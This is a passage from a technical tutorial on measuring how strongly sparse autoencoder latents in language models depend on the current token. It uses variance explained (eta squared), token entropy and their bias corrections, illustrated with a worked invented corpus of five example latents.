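# Measuring how much a sparse autoencoder latent depends on the current token

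## What it means for a latent to depend on the current token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned set called the dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. Researchers train SAEs because the learned directions tend to be easier to describe than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Some latents turn on wherever a particular word appears, while others turn on throughout a passage about some subject, whatever the word. Several scores measure this difference, all based on the same account of how text becomes an activation.

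### From text to latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A token type is an entry in that vocabulary, and an occurrence is one appearance of it. The phrase "the bank on the river bank" has six occurrences of four types. Vocabularies usually have separate entries for "bank" and "Bank", and for the same letters with and without a leading space, so one word may correspond to several types. The current token is the token at the position being considered, and the context is all the tokens before it.

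Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers at every position and update it layer by layer. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up by the token's index in the vocabulary. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. In models that generate text from left to right, attention cannot reach later positions, so the vector at a position depends on the current token and the context before it.

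An SAE takes one such vector $x$ and computes two things:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with the input (after subtracting a constant vector from the input), adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result for latent $j$, written $f_j(x)$, is that latent's activation. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's decoder direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained the SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, with a penalty on the size of the activations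 that pushes most of them to zero. Later designs replace ReLU with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations (TopK) or zeroes everything below a learned threshold (JumpReLU).

Dictionaries are much larger than the vectors they rewrite. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed public dictionaries for the small model GPT-2, which have 24,576 latents per layer for a vector of 768 numbers.

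A latent is active at a position when its activation there is above zero, or above some stated threshold. Many papers use "feature" and "latent" interchangeably, but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "feature" for a concept that the model works with and "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode such a concept.

### Why a deep activation still carries its own token

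The encoder receives only the vector $x$, not the token itself, so a latent in a late layer can depend on the current token only if the residual stream still contains information about that token after many layers have added to the stream.

The transformer's structure gives a reason to expect this dependence. The token's embedding is one of the terms summed in the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that information there persists unless a later layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by writing out the negative of what they read in. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an ordinary transformer looks up the token's index only once, at the embedding, whereas in many models every attention layer receives the token's position again. How much of the token's information survives therefore has to be measured.

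One way to test whether the vector at a given layer encodes the current token is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the token from that vector. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, did this for every layer of several models, including members of the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Their probes performed best in the earliest layers and worst in roughly the middle half of the network. Performance then partly recovered before declining again near the output.

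*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports a compatible result for BERT, a model whose attention runs in both directions. Tokens remain mostly identifiable at all twelve layers, though less so in the deeper ones. A transformation fitted at the first layer dropped below 70% accuracy at layers 11 and 12, so how the vector encodes the token must change between layers.

A successful probe shows that the token can be recovered from the vector, but the token could still account for only a small part of it. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared the whole vector at the last position of 38,000 prompts with the vectors that single tokens produce with no text before them. The similarity was very high in every model and layer they tried. In more than 20% of prompts, the closest single-token vector belonged to the prompt's own last token or a near-identical variant, even in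 a model with a vocabulary of 256,000, where such a match would almost never happen by chance. In the remaining prompts, possibly a majority, some other token's vector was closer, so context also changes the vector.

Word form can also affect activations more than meaning does. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared MLP neuron activations on pairs of sentences. Some pairs shared a word in two different senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, and others shared a meaning but used different words. Across nine models and 407 ambiguous words, the shared word produced more similar activations than the shared meaning. In GPT-2 this advantage shrank with depth but did not disappear. It fell from 0.74 to 0.29 on a ratio where 1 would mean that word form accounts for all of the overlap.

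The main caveat comes from Jaiswal and colleagues, who put pairs of similar tokens into otherwise identical sentences in a model with a billion parameters. The pairs included "their" and "there", two drug names, and two years such as 1847 and 1851. The vectors for the two tokens stayed very close through most of the network, and those for numerals remained close even in the final layer. This need not contradict the probing results, because a probe could still tell apart vectors that are close together. But when a dictionary has a limited number of latents, there is little benefit in using separate ones for tokens with nearly identical vectors, so one would expect those tokens to share a latent.

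### An activation as a function of two inputs

Since the vector at a position depends only on the current token and the context, so does every latent that reads it. For latent $j$ at position $i$,

$$z_j(i) = g_j(t_i, c_i), \qquad c_i = (t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $t_i$ is the current token and $c_i$ the context. A purely lexical latent is one whose $g_j$ ignores $c_i$. A purely contextual latent ignores $t_i$. Real latents can use both, and the two inputs need not simply add up, since a latent may require a certain token and a certain context together.

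Bricken and colleagues found examples of all of these in a one-layer model. Some latents fired on a single token, apparently every time it appeared. Others fired throughout a kind of text, such as DNA sequences. Many depended on both the token and its context, such as the latent for "the" in mathematical prose, and one dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different settings. The mix also depended on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary had one latent for the token "P" at the start of a word, while larger ones had many latents for "P" in different contexts. So calling a latent lexical describes it only within one dictionary, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats every occurrence of the token alike.

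In this definition, "context" includes anything from the word just before to the topic of the whole document. Dooms and Wilhelm describe a latent that fires on whatever token follows "sorry" or "apologize". It is contextual in the strict sense, because the current token hardly matters, but it isn't abstract. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes latents that depend on broader context. Some track how far a position is from the start of the text or paragraph, and others stay on for long stretches and switch off when the subject changes.

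### Three questions about one latent

Calling a latent "token-dependent" can mean at least three things, and a latent may satisfy one of them while failing another.

A token is sufficient for a latent if the token alone turns the latent on. The strictest version requires the latent to be active when the token has no context, so $g_j(t, \varnothing) > 0$. A weaker version requires the latent to be active on every occurrence of the token in some corpus. A token can meet one version and fail the other, because every context in the corpus might happen to help activate the latent, and because a token with nothing before it is an unusual input.

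Conversely, a latent is exclusive to a token if it fires only on that token, so that $g_j(t', c)$ is zero for every other token $t'$ in every context. Bricken and colleagues draw a parallel distinction between specificity (when the latent is on, the hypothesised pattern is usually present) and sensitivity (when the pattern is present, the latent is usually on). Their latent for Arabic script was highly specific, since Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. But it was not fully sensitive, because it repeatedly failed to fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different latent fired instead. Specificity also rose with the latent's activation, from 25% where it was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5.

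A latent depends on context at a token $t$ if its value can change while the token stays fixed, that is, if $g_j(t, c)$ differs from $g_j(t, c')$ for some pair of contexts. This can be true even when the token is sufficient to turn the latent on. For example, a latent might take the value 2 whenever "bank" means a river bank and 3 whenever it means a financial one, so that "bank" always turns it on but the context sets its strength. The same latent can depend on context at some tokens and not at others.

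Changing the context can easily change which latents are active on a fixed token. Bolik and colleagues took sentences of the form "This is a shovel", put up to five adjectives before the noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Some of the latents active on the bare noun were no longer active once adjectives were added, even though the noun still described the object. The adjectives therefore did not simply add new latents to those already active.

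### What is at stake in a label

People usually name a latent after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts rarely show whether a word or a subject caused the activation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a common method for finding "reasoning features", collecting latents that responded more to step-by-step reasoning than to other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these latents activated when a few associated tokens were inserted into text without reasoning. A monitor built on such a latent would detect words like "wait" even where there was no reasoning. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many latents in public dictionaries respond mainly to single tokens, so the risk isn't limited to reasoning features.

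It is also a mistake to conclude that a latent encodes a word's form just because it responds equally to the word's different senses. Equal responses show only that one kind of context has little effect once the word is fixed. Ait Hou and Hwa report that between 18% and 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words respond about equally to both senses, which they interpret as a sign that the latents encode word form. One of their examples has an automatic label about "intensifying adjectives and adverbs", yet it fires on 47.5% of all inputs and responds about equally to the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win". The label is clearly wrong, but the latent also fails exclusivity badly, because it fires on too many unrelated words to identify any of them.

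### An invented corpus and five latents

We can work out every score by hand for a small artificial corpus with 1,000 positions and 50 token types, each occurring exactly 20 times. Real text is far more uneven. Jaiswal and colleagues report that the most frequent 1% of tokens make up about 80% of all occurrences. In the artificial corpus, two occurrences of each type are in medical text, for a total of 100 medical positions. One type is "bank", which has its financial sense in 10 occurrences, refers to a riverside in 8, and appears in "blood bank" in the 2 medical ones. Ten other types are the number words from "one" to "ten".

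Five latents have the following definitions:

- A has value 1 on every "bank".
- B has value 1 on financial "bank" only.
- C has value 1 on every occurrence of the ten number words.
- D has value 1 on every token in medical text.
- E has value 10 on every "bank" and value 1 on every other token in medical text.

Everywhere else their values are zero. The table gives the value of each latent on each group of positions.

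| Group of positions | Size | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", financial | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "bank", riverside | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "bank", in medical text | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Number words, in medical text | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number words, elsewhere | 180 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other 39 types, in medical text | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
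| Other 39 types, elsewhere | 702 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Active positions** | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 118 |
| **Types with an active position** | 50 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Latent A is a standard example of a lexical latent. In this corpus, it fires on every "bank" and on no other token, regardless of context. Latent B also fires only on "bank", but it needs the right context as well, like the latent for "the" in mathematics. The corpus has no "bank" without preceding text, so we can't tell from it whether B would fire there.

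Like A, C does not depend on context, but it fires on more than one word. Dooms and Wilhelm list a real latent of this kind, which fires on numbers, in a GPT-2 dictionary. D does not depend on the current token at all and resembles the latents that fire on whole kinds of text. E is strong and constant on "bank", but on the other 49 types it is weak and depends entirely on whether the text is medical. "Bank" accounts for only 20 of E's 118 active positions, but E's activation there is ten times as high, so a score that counts positions will give a different result from one that weights them by activation.

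## Computing the share of variance that token identity explains

One way to score a latent is to measure how well the current token alone predicts its activation. Knowing that the token is "bank" determines latent A's activation but doesn't help predict latent D's. The variance explained by token identity measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the variance across token types of the latent's mean activation, divided by the latent's total variance. Statisticians call this ratio eta squared ($\eta^2$) and use it to compare groups of any kind, such as exam results in different subjects or, in this case, activations on different token types.

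### Derivation

Take one latent and a corpus of $N$ positions containing $K$ token types. Let $z_i$ be the activation at position $i$ and $\bar z$ its mean over the whole corpus. Type $t$ has $n_t$ occurrences, and $\bar z_t$ is the latent's mean activation on them. The distance of any activation from the overall mean has two parts:

$$z_i - \bar z = (z_i - \bar z_{t_i}) + (\bar z_{t_i} - \bar z)$$

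Squaring this and summing over all positions produces two sums of squares and a cross term. The cross term is zero. Within one token type the second bracket is constant, and the first brackets add up to zero because they are distances from that type's own mean. This leaves

$$\underbrace{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z_{t_i})^2}_{\text{within tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_t n_t(\bar z_t - \bar z)^2}_{\text{between tokens}}$$

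and the score is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{between tokens}}{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{\text{within tokens}}{\text{total}}.$$

Each token type counts in proportion to its frequency. The token and its context together determine a latent's activation exactly, so there is no measurement noise, and any variation within a token type must come from context. Variation between token types is harder to interpret because some words occur mainly in certain contexts.

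### Procedure

1. Run the model over the corpus and read the latent at every position, including the positions where it is zero. Leave out padding and start-of-text markers.
2. For each token type, keep a count of its occurrences and a running sum of the latent's activations on them. Also keep one running sum of squared activations over all positions.
3. Divide each type's sum by its count to get $\bar z_t$, and divide the sum over all types by $N$ to get $\bar z$.
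4. Compute the between-token sum from these means. The total is the sum of squared activations minus $N\bar z^2$.
5. Divide the between-token sum by the total.

Computing this share takes one pass through the text and doesn't require storing individual activations. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) estimated that storing the neuron activations of two models over 100 million tokens would take 36 petabytes, so it used running sums to compute correlations. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 latents and a vocabulary of 50,257, the table of per-token sums has about 1.2 billion entries, most of them zero, and takes roughly 5 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

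The procedure gives these results for the five invented latents:

| Latent | Total variance | Between-token variance | $\eta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every "bank" | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 1.00 |
| B: financial "bank" | 0.0099 | 0.0049 | 0.495 |
| C: ten number words | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 1.00 |
| D: medical text | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 |
| E: strong on "bank", weak in medical text | 2.0092 | 1.9210 | 0.956 |

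For B, the mean activation is 0.5 on "bank", 0 on every other type and 0.01 overall. "Bank" fills 2% of the corpus, so the between-token variance is $0.02 \times 0.5^2 - 0.01^2 = 0.0049$. More generally, if a word fills a fraction $p$ of the corpus and a latent fires at constant strength on a fraction $q$ of its occurrences and nowhere else, the latent's score is $q(1-p)/(1-pq)$, which is close to $q$ when the word is uncommon. B scores about one half because it fires on half of the occurrences of "bank", and firing on no other word adds little to its score.

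A and C tie at 1.00, although A fires on one word and C on ten, because the score measures whether the token determines the activation, regardless of how many tokens share it. Token entropy captures that number. E scores almost as high, even though at 98 of its 118 active positions the context determines whether it fires, because variance depends on squares, so an activation of 10 counts about a hundred times as much as an activation of 1.

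### The same score as a squared correlation

Suppose a predictor looks up the current token and outputs the latent's mean activation on that type, $m_i = \bar z_{t_i}$. The covariance between $z$ and $m$ equals the variance of $m$, because $m$ is constant within a type and the activations there average to $m$. The squared correlation is therefore

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,m)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(z)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \eta^2.$$

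$\eta^2$ is the highest squared correlation with the latent that any predictor based only on the current token can reach on the text used to compute it. It therefore limits how well any description that mentions only the current token can predict the latent on that text.

Work on automated interpretability, in which one language model describes another's units, has used this predictor as a baseline. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. A language model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and they usually scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and true activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the baseline as a table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token.

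These baseline scores are correlations, so only their squares are comparable with $\eta^2$. A correlation of 0.5 means that the token explains 25% of the variance, and latent B would score 0.70 on the correlation scale. The baseline can also help find contextual units, because a neuron that a token table predicts badly must depend on something else. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Dan Mossing with finding many non-trivial neurons, including neurons for similes, by comparison with token baselines.

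*Neuron to Graph* (2023) uses a similar table, but stores the neuron's largest activation on each token in ten training examples instead of the mean, and outputs zero for tokens absent from those examples. The table is tested on whether it correctly predicts when the neuron fires, meaning that its activation passes a threshold. A single strong activation is enough for the table to predict firing on every occurrence of that token, so it finds most true firings but also produces many false alarms. If the whole invented corpus served as training text, the table for D would contain all 50 types and predict firing everywhere. It would catch all 100 active positions, but only 10% of its predictions would be right. The mean-based score for D is 0. Dooms and Wilhelm extend the per-token table from one unit to the whole activation vector.

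$\eta^2$ is observational evidence, so a high value doesn't show that the latent affects what the model does with the token. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluates explanations in two modes. The observational mode checks whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that fit the explanation, and the other intervenes on the neuron to check whether it has the causal role that the explanation implies.

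### Testing one word at a time

An earlier version of the score used two groups instead of one group per token type. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons that had a close counterpart in each of the others. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their threshold. To describe these neurons, the researchers wrote several hundred yes-or-no labels for tokens, such as whether the token contains a digit or is in capitals. For each neuron and each label $y$ they computed

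$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(z \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(z \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(z)},$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of positions with a positive label and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. This is $\eta^2$ for two groups.

The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires on nearly every occurrence of one word or word fragment and on little else. Most unigram neurons were in the first two layers, and many had near-duplicates for the same word. Some duplicates responded differently to variants of the word, such as "on" with or without a leading space or a capital letter. Grouping by exact token type keeps these variants apart. Merging them under one label for "on" would lower the score of a neuron that responds to only one variant.

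Single-word labels can badly underestimate how much a latent depends on the token if the latent responds to several words. Latent C, for example, is 1 at all 20 positions where the label "the token is 'one'" is true, so its variance there is zero. It is also 1 at 180 of the other 980 positions, where its variance is 0.1499. The formula gives $1 - 0.98 \times 0.1499 / 0.16$, or about 0.08. Each of the other nine number words also explains 8%, so a search through single-word labels would find only weak explanations. A label covering all ten words would explain all of C's variance, but someone would have to think of it first. Using the full set of token types explains all of it without requiring anyone to guess the right label.

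Yes-or-no labels have the advantage that they can describe context. For example, the label "this position is in medical text" explains 100% of the variance in latent D and 4.3% of the variance in latent E.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that seemed to depend only on the previous token, firing when that token contained a comma. They reran their word tests with each position labelled by the token before it and found many more previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6. The same change works for $\eta^2$ if positions are grouped by $t_{i-1}$ instead of $t_i$. This is a useful check on any latent with a low current-token score, because the latent may depend on the previous token and not on the subject of the passage. The latent that fires after "sorry" or "apologize" should score low on the current token and higher on the previous one.

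### Rare tokens inflate the score

If a token type occurs only once, its mean activation equals its only activation, so it adds nothing to the within-token sum. This raises every latent's score, whether or not the latent depends on the token. Randomly reassigning the latent's activations to positions in the same text and recomputing the score shows how large this effect is.

After shuffling, the mean for a type with $n_t$ occurrences has an expected squared distance from $\bar z$ of $S^2(1/n_t - 1/N)$, where $S^2$ is the total sum of squares divided by $N-1$. Multiplying by $n_t$ and adding over all $K$ types gives $S^2(K-1)$. Dividing by the total sum of squares gives

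$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta^2_{\text{shuffled}}\big] = \frac{K-1}{N-1}.$$

This holds for any latent with some variance and for any distribution of word frequencies. In the invented corpus, the baseline is 49/999, or 0.049. In a sample of 100,000 positions containing 15,000 types, it is about 0.15, so token identity would appear to explain 15% of the variance of a latent that does not depend on the token. Grouping by pairs of tokens would raise the baseline further, since most pairs are rare.

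For latents that seldom fire, shuffled scores vary widely around their average. If a latent is active at only one position, its score is about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of times that position's token occurs in the corpus. This is 1.00 for a name that occurs only once and almost 0 for "the". It is therefore better to compare the real score with the whole distribution of scores from many shuffles. A larger corpus also helps, since a latent active at one position in 100,000 has only about ten active positions in a million tokens.

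Statisticians correct this bias with an adjusted version called epsilon squared:

$$\varepsilon^2 = 1 - (1-\eta^2)\,\frac{N-1}{N-K}$$

*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* (Peres, 2025) describes epsilon squared as the bias-corrected form of eta squared. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends either epsilon squared or the similar omega squared. According to *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, the correction usually makes little difference. That is reasonable for an experiment with a few groups, but the correction matters more for a corpus with thousands of rare token types. With 15,000 types in 100,000 positions, it lowers an eta squared of 0.50 to 0.41.

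In the invented corpus, the correction leaves A and C at 1.00 and lowers B to 0.469, E to 0.954, and D to −0.052. D becomes negative because its active positions are spread more evenly over the token types than expected by chance.

The adjustment assumes that activations vary about equally within every token type, which is unlikely. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measured how far each token's activation vectors spread around their mean. In the sixth layer of BERT, the spread was 254.2 for "once" but only 81.1 for "winked", and it was generally larger for frequent tokens. If latents behave the same way, frequent tokens dominate the estimate of within-token variance, and the adjustment subtracts too much for rare tokens.

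Testing the per-token means on held-out text avoids that assumption. The means are computed on one half of the corpus and used to predict activations in the other half, with the overall mean used for token types that the first half lacks. The share of variance explained is then one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction error to the total sum of squares in the second half. This estimate tends to be slightly low, because means from a few occurrences are noisy, and it can be negative. Each document should go entirely into one half. If a rare name appears five times in one medical article, splitting by position would put some of those occurrences in each half, and the name would appear to predict a latent that responds to medicine.

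The easiest remedy is to set a minimum count per token. If every type has at least $n$ occurrences, the shuffled baseline cannot exceed $1/n$. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira kept only tokens with between 10 and 100,000 occurrences, which caps the baseline at 0.1, though they call this range ad hoc. A minimum count also removes latents for rare words from the analysis, and some of those may be the most lexical in the dictionary.

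### Which positions to include

SAE latents are zero at most positions, but excluding those positions makes the score undefined or misleading for a latent that fires only on a single word. Latent A has the same value at all 20 of its active positions, so its variance there is zero and the score is 0/0. If its activation varied a little with context, the score would be exactly 0, the lowest possible, because all the active positions belong to one token type and there is no variance between types.

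B, C and D are also undefined on their active positions, since each has a constant value there. E rises to 1.00 because leaving out the zeros removes the evidence that context switches it on and off. The restricted version measures only whether the token sets the strength of a latent that is already on. That can be worth knowing for a latent that fires on many token types, but the measure needs a different name.

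Extreme activations cause the opposite problem, since a few included positions can outweigh all the rest. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that a few tokens have activation vectors ten to a hundred times longer than any others. The first token of every text sample is one of them, and in Qwen3-8B a sample sometimes contains a second, often a digit. These tokens make up fewer than one in a thousand, but if left in, they would dominate the paper's measure of how well SAEs reconstruct activations, because it adds up squared errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a single direction accounts for 93–94% of the activation variance at two layers of Pythia-1.4B, though only 11% at the final layer.

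Both papers measure whole vectors, but a latent that responds to these extreme vectors could have the same problem, and its score could move either way. If latent A also had an activation of 100 on one occurrence of the word "one", at the start of a text, its score would fall from 1.00 to 0.05, because its activation on the other 19 occurrences is zero. If the corpus contained one start-of-text marker and latent D had an activation of 100 on it, D's score would rise from 0 to 0.99, because the marker is a token type of its own. The procedure therefore leaves out start markers, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their correlations, along with padding and newlines. Where the model adds no marker, it makes sense to drop the first position of each text as well. Recomputing the score without the latent's few largest activations will show whether other extreme values are distorting it.

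### Words that belong to one subject

D scores 0 only because the invented corpus spreads medical text evenly over all 50 token types. In real text, a word such as "dialysis" occurs mostly in medical passages, so a latent for medical text will have a high mean activation on it. Token identity then explains part of the latent's variance, even though the latent's activation doesn't depend on the current token.

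In the extreme case, five types with 20 occurrences each could make up all 100 medical positions and never appear elsewhere. D would still be 1 in medical text and 0 elsewhere, but its score would be 1.00. A latent that fires on those five words in any context would have the same activations on this corpus. More text of the same kind, held-out means and bias corrections would not distinguish the two latents. That would require text that uses the words outside medicine, or medical text without them. A high $\eta^2$ means that the token predicts the latent in a given corpus, but does not establish that the latent responds to the token.

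### Earlier measures for whole vectors

Researchers asked how much a word's identity explains before SAEs were common, but about whole activation vectors. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, proposed a measure called maximum explainable variance. For one word in one layer, put the vectors from all its occurrences side by side in a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, in decreasing order. The measure is

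$$\mathrm{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the single best direction. Ethayarajh treats it as an upper bound on how well one fixed vector could replace the word's context-dependent ones. The study covered BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo, and left out words with fewer than five different contexts.

Vectors in these models tend to point in similar directions regardless of the word, which raises the share for every word. Ethayarajh therefore computed the same share for a random mixture of words and subtracted it. The average in GPT-2 was around 30% for layers 2 to 11 before this adjustment, and the adjusted average was below 5% in every layer of all three models.

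The 5% figure is for maximum explainable variance, so it doesn't imply that token identity explains under 5% of the variance in the sense of $\eta^2$. Maximum explainable variance is computed for one word at a time, so it leaves out the differences between words' means, which are the source of all between-token variance. It also measures squared length from zero rather than from a mean, and it allows a different multiple of the best direction for each occurrence. It cannot score a single latent, because a latent has one number per position, so its matrix has only one singular value and the ratio is always 1.

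Yamagiwa and Shimodaira use a measure much closer to $\eta^2$. They split the total variance of the activation vectors into between-token and within-token parts by applying the identity above to squared distances between vectors. The between-token share is the average of $\eta^2$ over the vector's coordinates, weighted by each coordinate's variance. They computed it for six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, on about 12 million token occurrences. In every model it fell with depth, so context accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

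*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) groups positions by both the current token and the task that the model has to infer from the text, then reports the fraction of the variance in the model's hidden vectors that remains. Late in the context, token and task together explain most of the variance. The paper also tests whether the two effects are additive. For latent E, the effects of the token and the medical label are very nearly additive, since the token explains 95.6% of the variance and the label 4.3%, leaving about 0.1% that depends on the combination.

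Results for vectors do not directly apply to latents, because an SAE sets weak activations to zero. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which an activation has a stable component along one direction and variation spread over $k-1$ others. If the variation has overall size $b$, its standard deviation along each direction is $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. With enough directions, this is small enough that a sparse encoder suppresses the variation and keeps the stable component. They apply this analysis to text about reasoning, but the same effect could give latents a higher $\eta^2$ than the vectors they come from if the token's contribution is concentrated in a few directions and the context's is spread over many.

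Papers on SAE latents from 2025 and 2026 rarely report this score, so there is little direct evidence on this point. Ma and colleagues rank tokens by a latent's mean activation, which is the first half of the calculation, but then report token concentration and entropy. Cho and colleagues use other measures of how closely a latent follows one token. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) applies the same variance identity to latents and tokens, using a single SAE trained on all layers of a model. However, it splits the variance of the layer at which a latent is active, not the variance of the latent's activation. The layer variance was about a hundred times greater across many tokens than for a single token, so a latent tends to be active at one layer for a given token and at different layers for different tokens.

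## Computing the entropy of the tokens a latent fires on

Token entropy separates latents A and C, which have the same variance explained. It tests how exclusive a latent is to particular tokens by measuring how widely its activity spreads over the vocabulary. The entropy is zero for a latent that fires on a single token type and rises as more types share the activity.

### Definition

Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's activity that falls on token type $t$, so that the shares add up to 1. The token entropy is

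$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

measured in bits. Types on which the latent never fires add nothing. If the activity divides equally among $m$ types, each share is $1/m$ and the entropy is $\log_2 m$. This makes $2^H$ an effective number of types: a latent with an entropy of 3 bits is as spread out as one that fires equally often on eight types.

The simplest way to define the shares is to count active positions. All of A's active positions are on "bank", so its entropy is 0. C's active positions are spread equally over ten number words, so its entropy is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. D fires twice on each of the 50 types, so its entropy is $\log_2 50 = 5.64$ bits, the maximum for this corpus.

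B also has an entropy of 0, because it fires only on "bank". It doesn't fire on half the occurrences of "bank", but the calculation leaves those positions out. A latent can therefore have low entropy and still depend on context. Variance explained does distinguish A from B.

### Two published versions

Papers that report token entropy disagree about which positions to include and how much each one counts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used one version in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used another in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). In the notation of the earlier sections, with $z_i$ for the activation at position $i$, their shares are

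$$p_t^{\text{Heap}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T,\; t_i = t} z_i}{\sum_{i \in T} z_i} \qquad\qquad p_t^{\text{Gerasimov}} = \frac{\#\{i : t_i = t,\ z_i > 0\}}{\#\{i : z_i > 0\}}$$

where $T$ is the set of positions in the latent's strongest examples, the same passages that a language model reads when it writes a description of the latent. Heap and colleagues thus weight each position by its activation and look only at the top of the range. Gerasimov and colleagues use every active position in a held-out text and give them all equal weight.

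*TopK Language Models* (2025) computes this entropy for the neurons of a language model, weighting tokens by activation over the whole corpus. Each token's share is its summed activation divided by the neuron's total activation. The paper describes these shares as based on the neuron's average response to each token, but its formula divides each token's summed activation by the length of the corpus, which cancels, rather than by the number of times that token occurs.

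These choices matter for a latent like E, which fires ten times more strongly on "bank" than on other tokens. Its 98 weak activations include two for each of the other 49 types.

- On its 20 strongest positions, all of which are "bank", its entropy is 0.
- Weighted by activation over the whole corpus, "bank" holds 200 of 298 units, or 67%, and every other type holds 0.7%. The entropy is 2.76 bits.
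- Counted over all active positions, "bank" has 20 of 118, or 17%, and every other type has 1.7%. The entropy is 5.32 bits.

The same latent thus looks like a pure word detector, a latent for about seven words, or a latent for about forty. All three results are correct, because E's strongest responses all come from one word but most of its active positions come from others. Weighting the entropy by squared activations, as variance does, would lower it to 0.53 bits, which fits E's high score on variance explained.

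The table gives all five latents under the three versions. Every activation of C and D is 1, so their "strongest" 20 positions are arbitrary, and their values in the last column are averages over random choices. B has only ten active positions.

| Latent | Counts, all active positions | Activation-weighted, all positions | Activation-weighted, top 20 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every "bank" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
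| B: financial "bank" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: ten number words | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.98 |
| D: medical text | 5.64 | 5.64 | 4.13 |
| E: strong on "bank", weak in medical text | 5.32 | 2.76 | 0 |

Counting has its own weakness, because it gives a barely active position the same weight as the strongest one. For example, most of the weakest activations of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent fell on other text, and counting them would raise the entropy considerably. A higher threshold for "active" reduces the problem, and reporting the entropy at two or three thresholds shows whether the result depends on the threshold.

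The activation-weighted version requires no data beyond the table of per-token activation sums from the variance calculation. Counting active positions requires a second table of the same size, and the top-example version requires storing each latent's strongest passages.

### Small samples and frequent words

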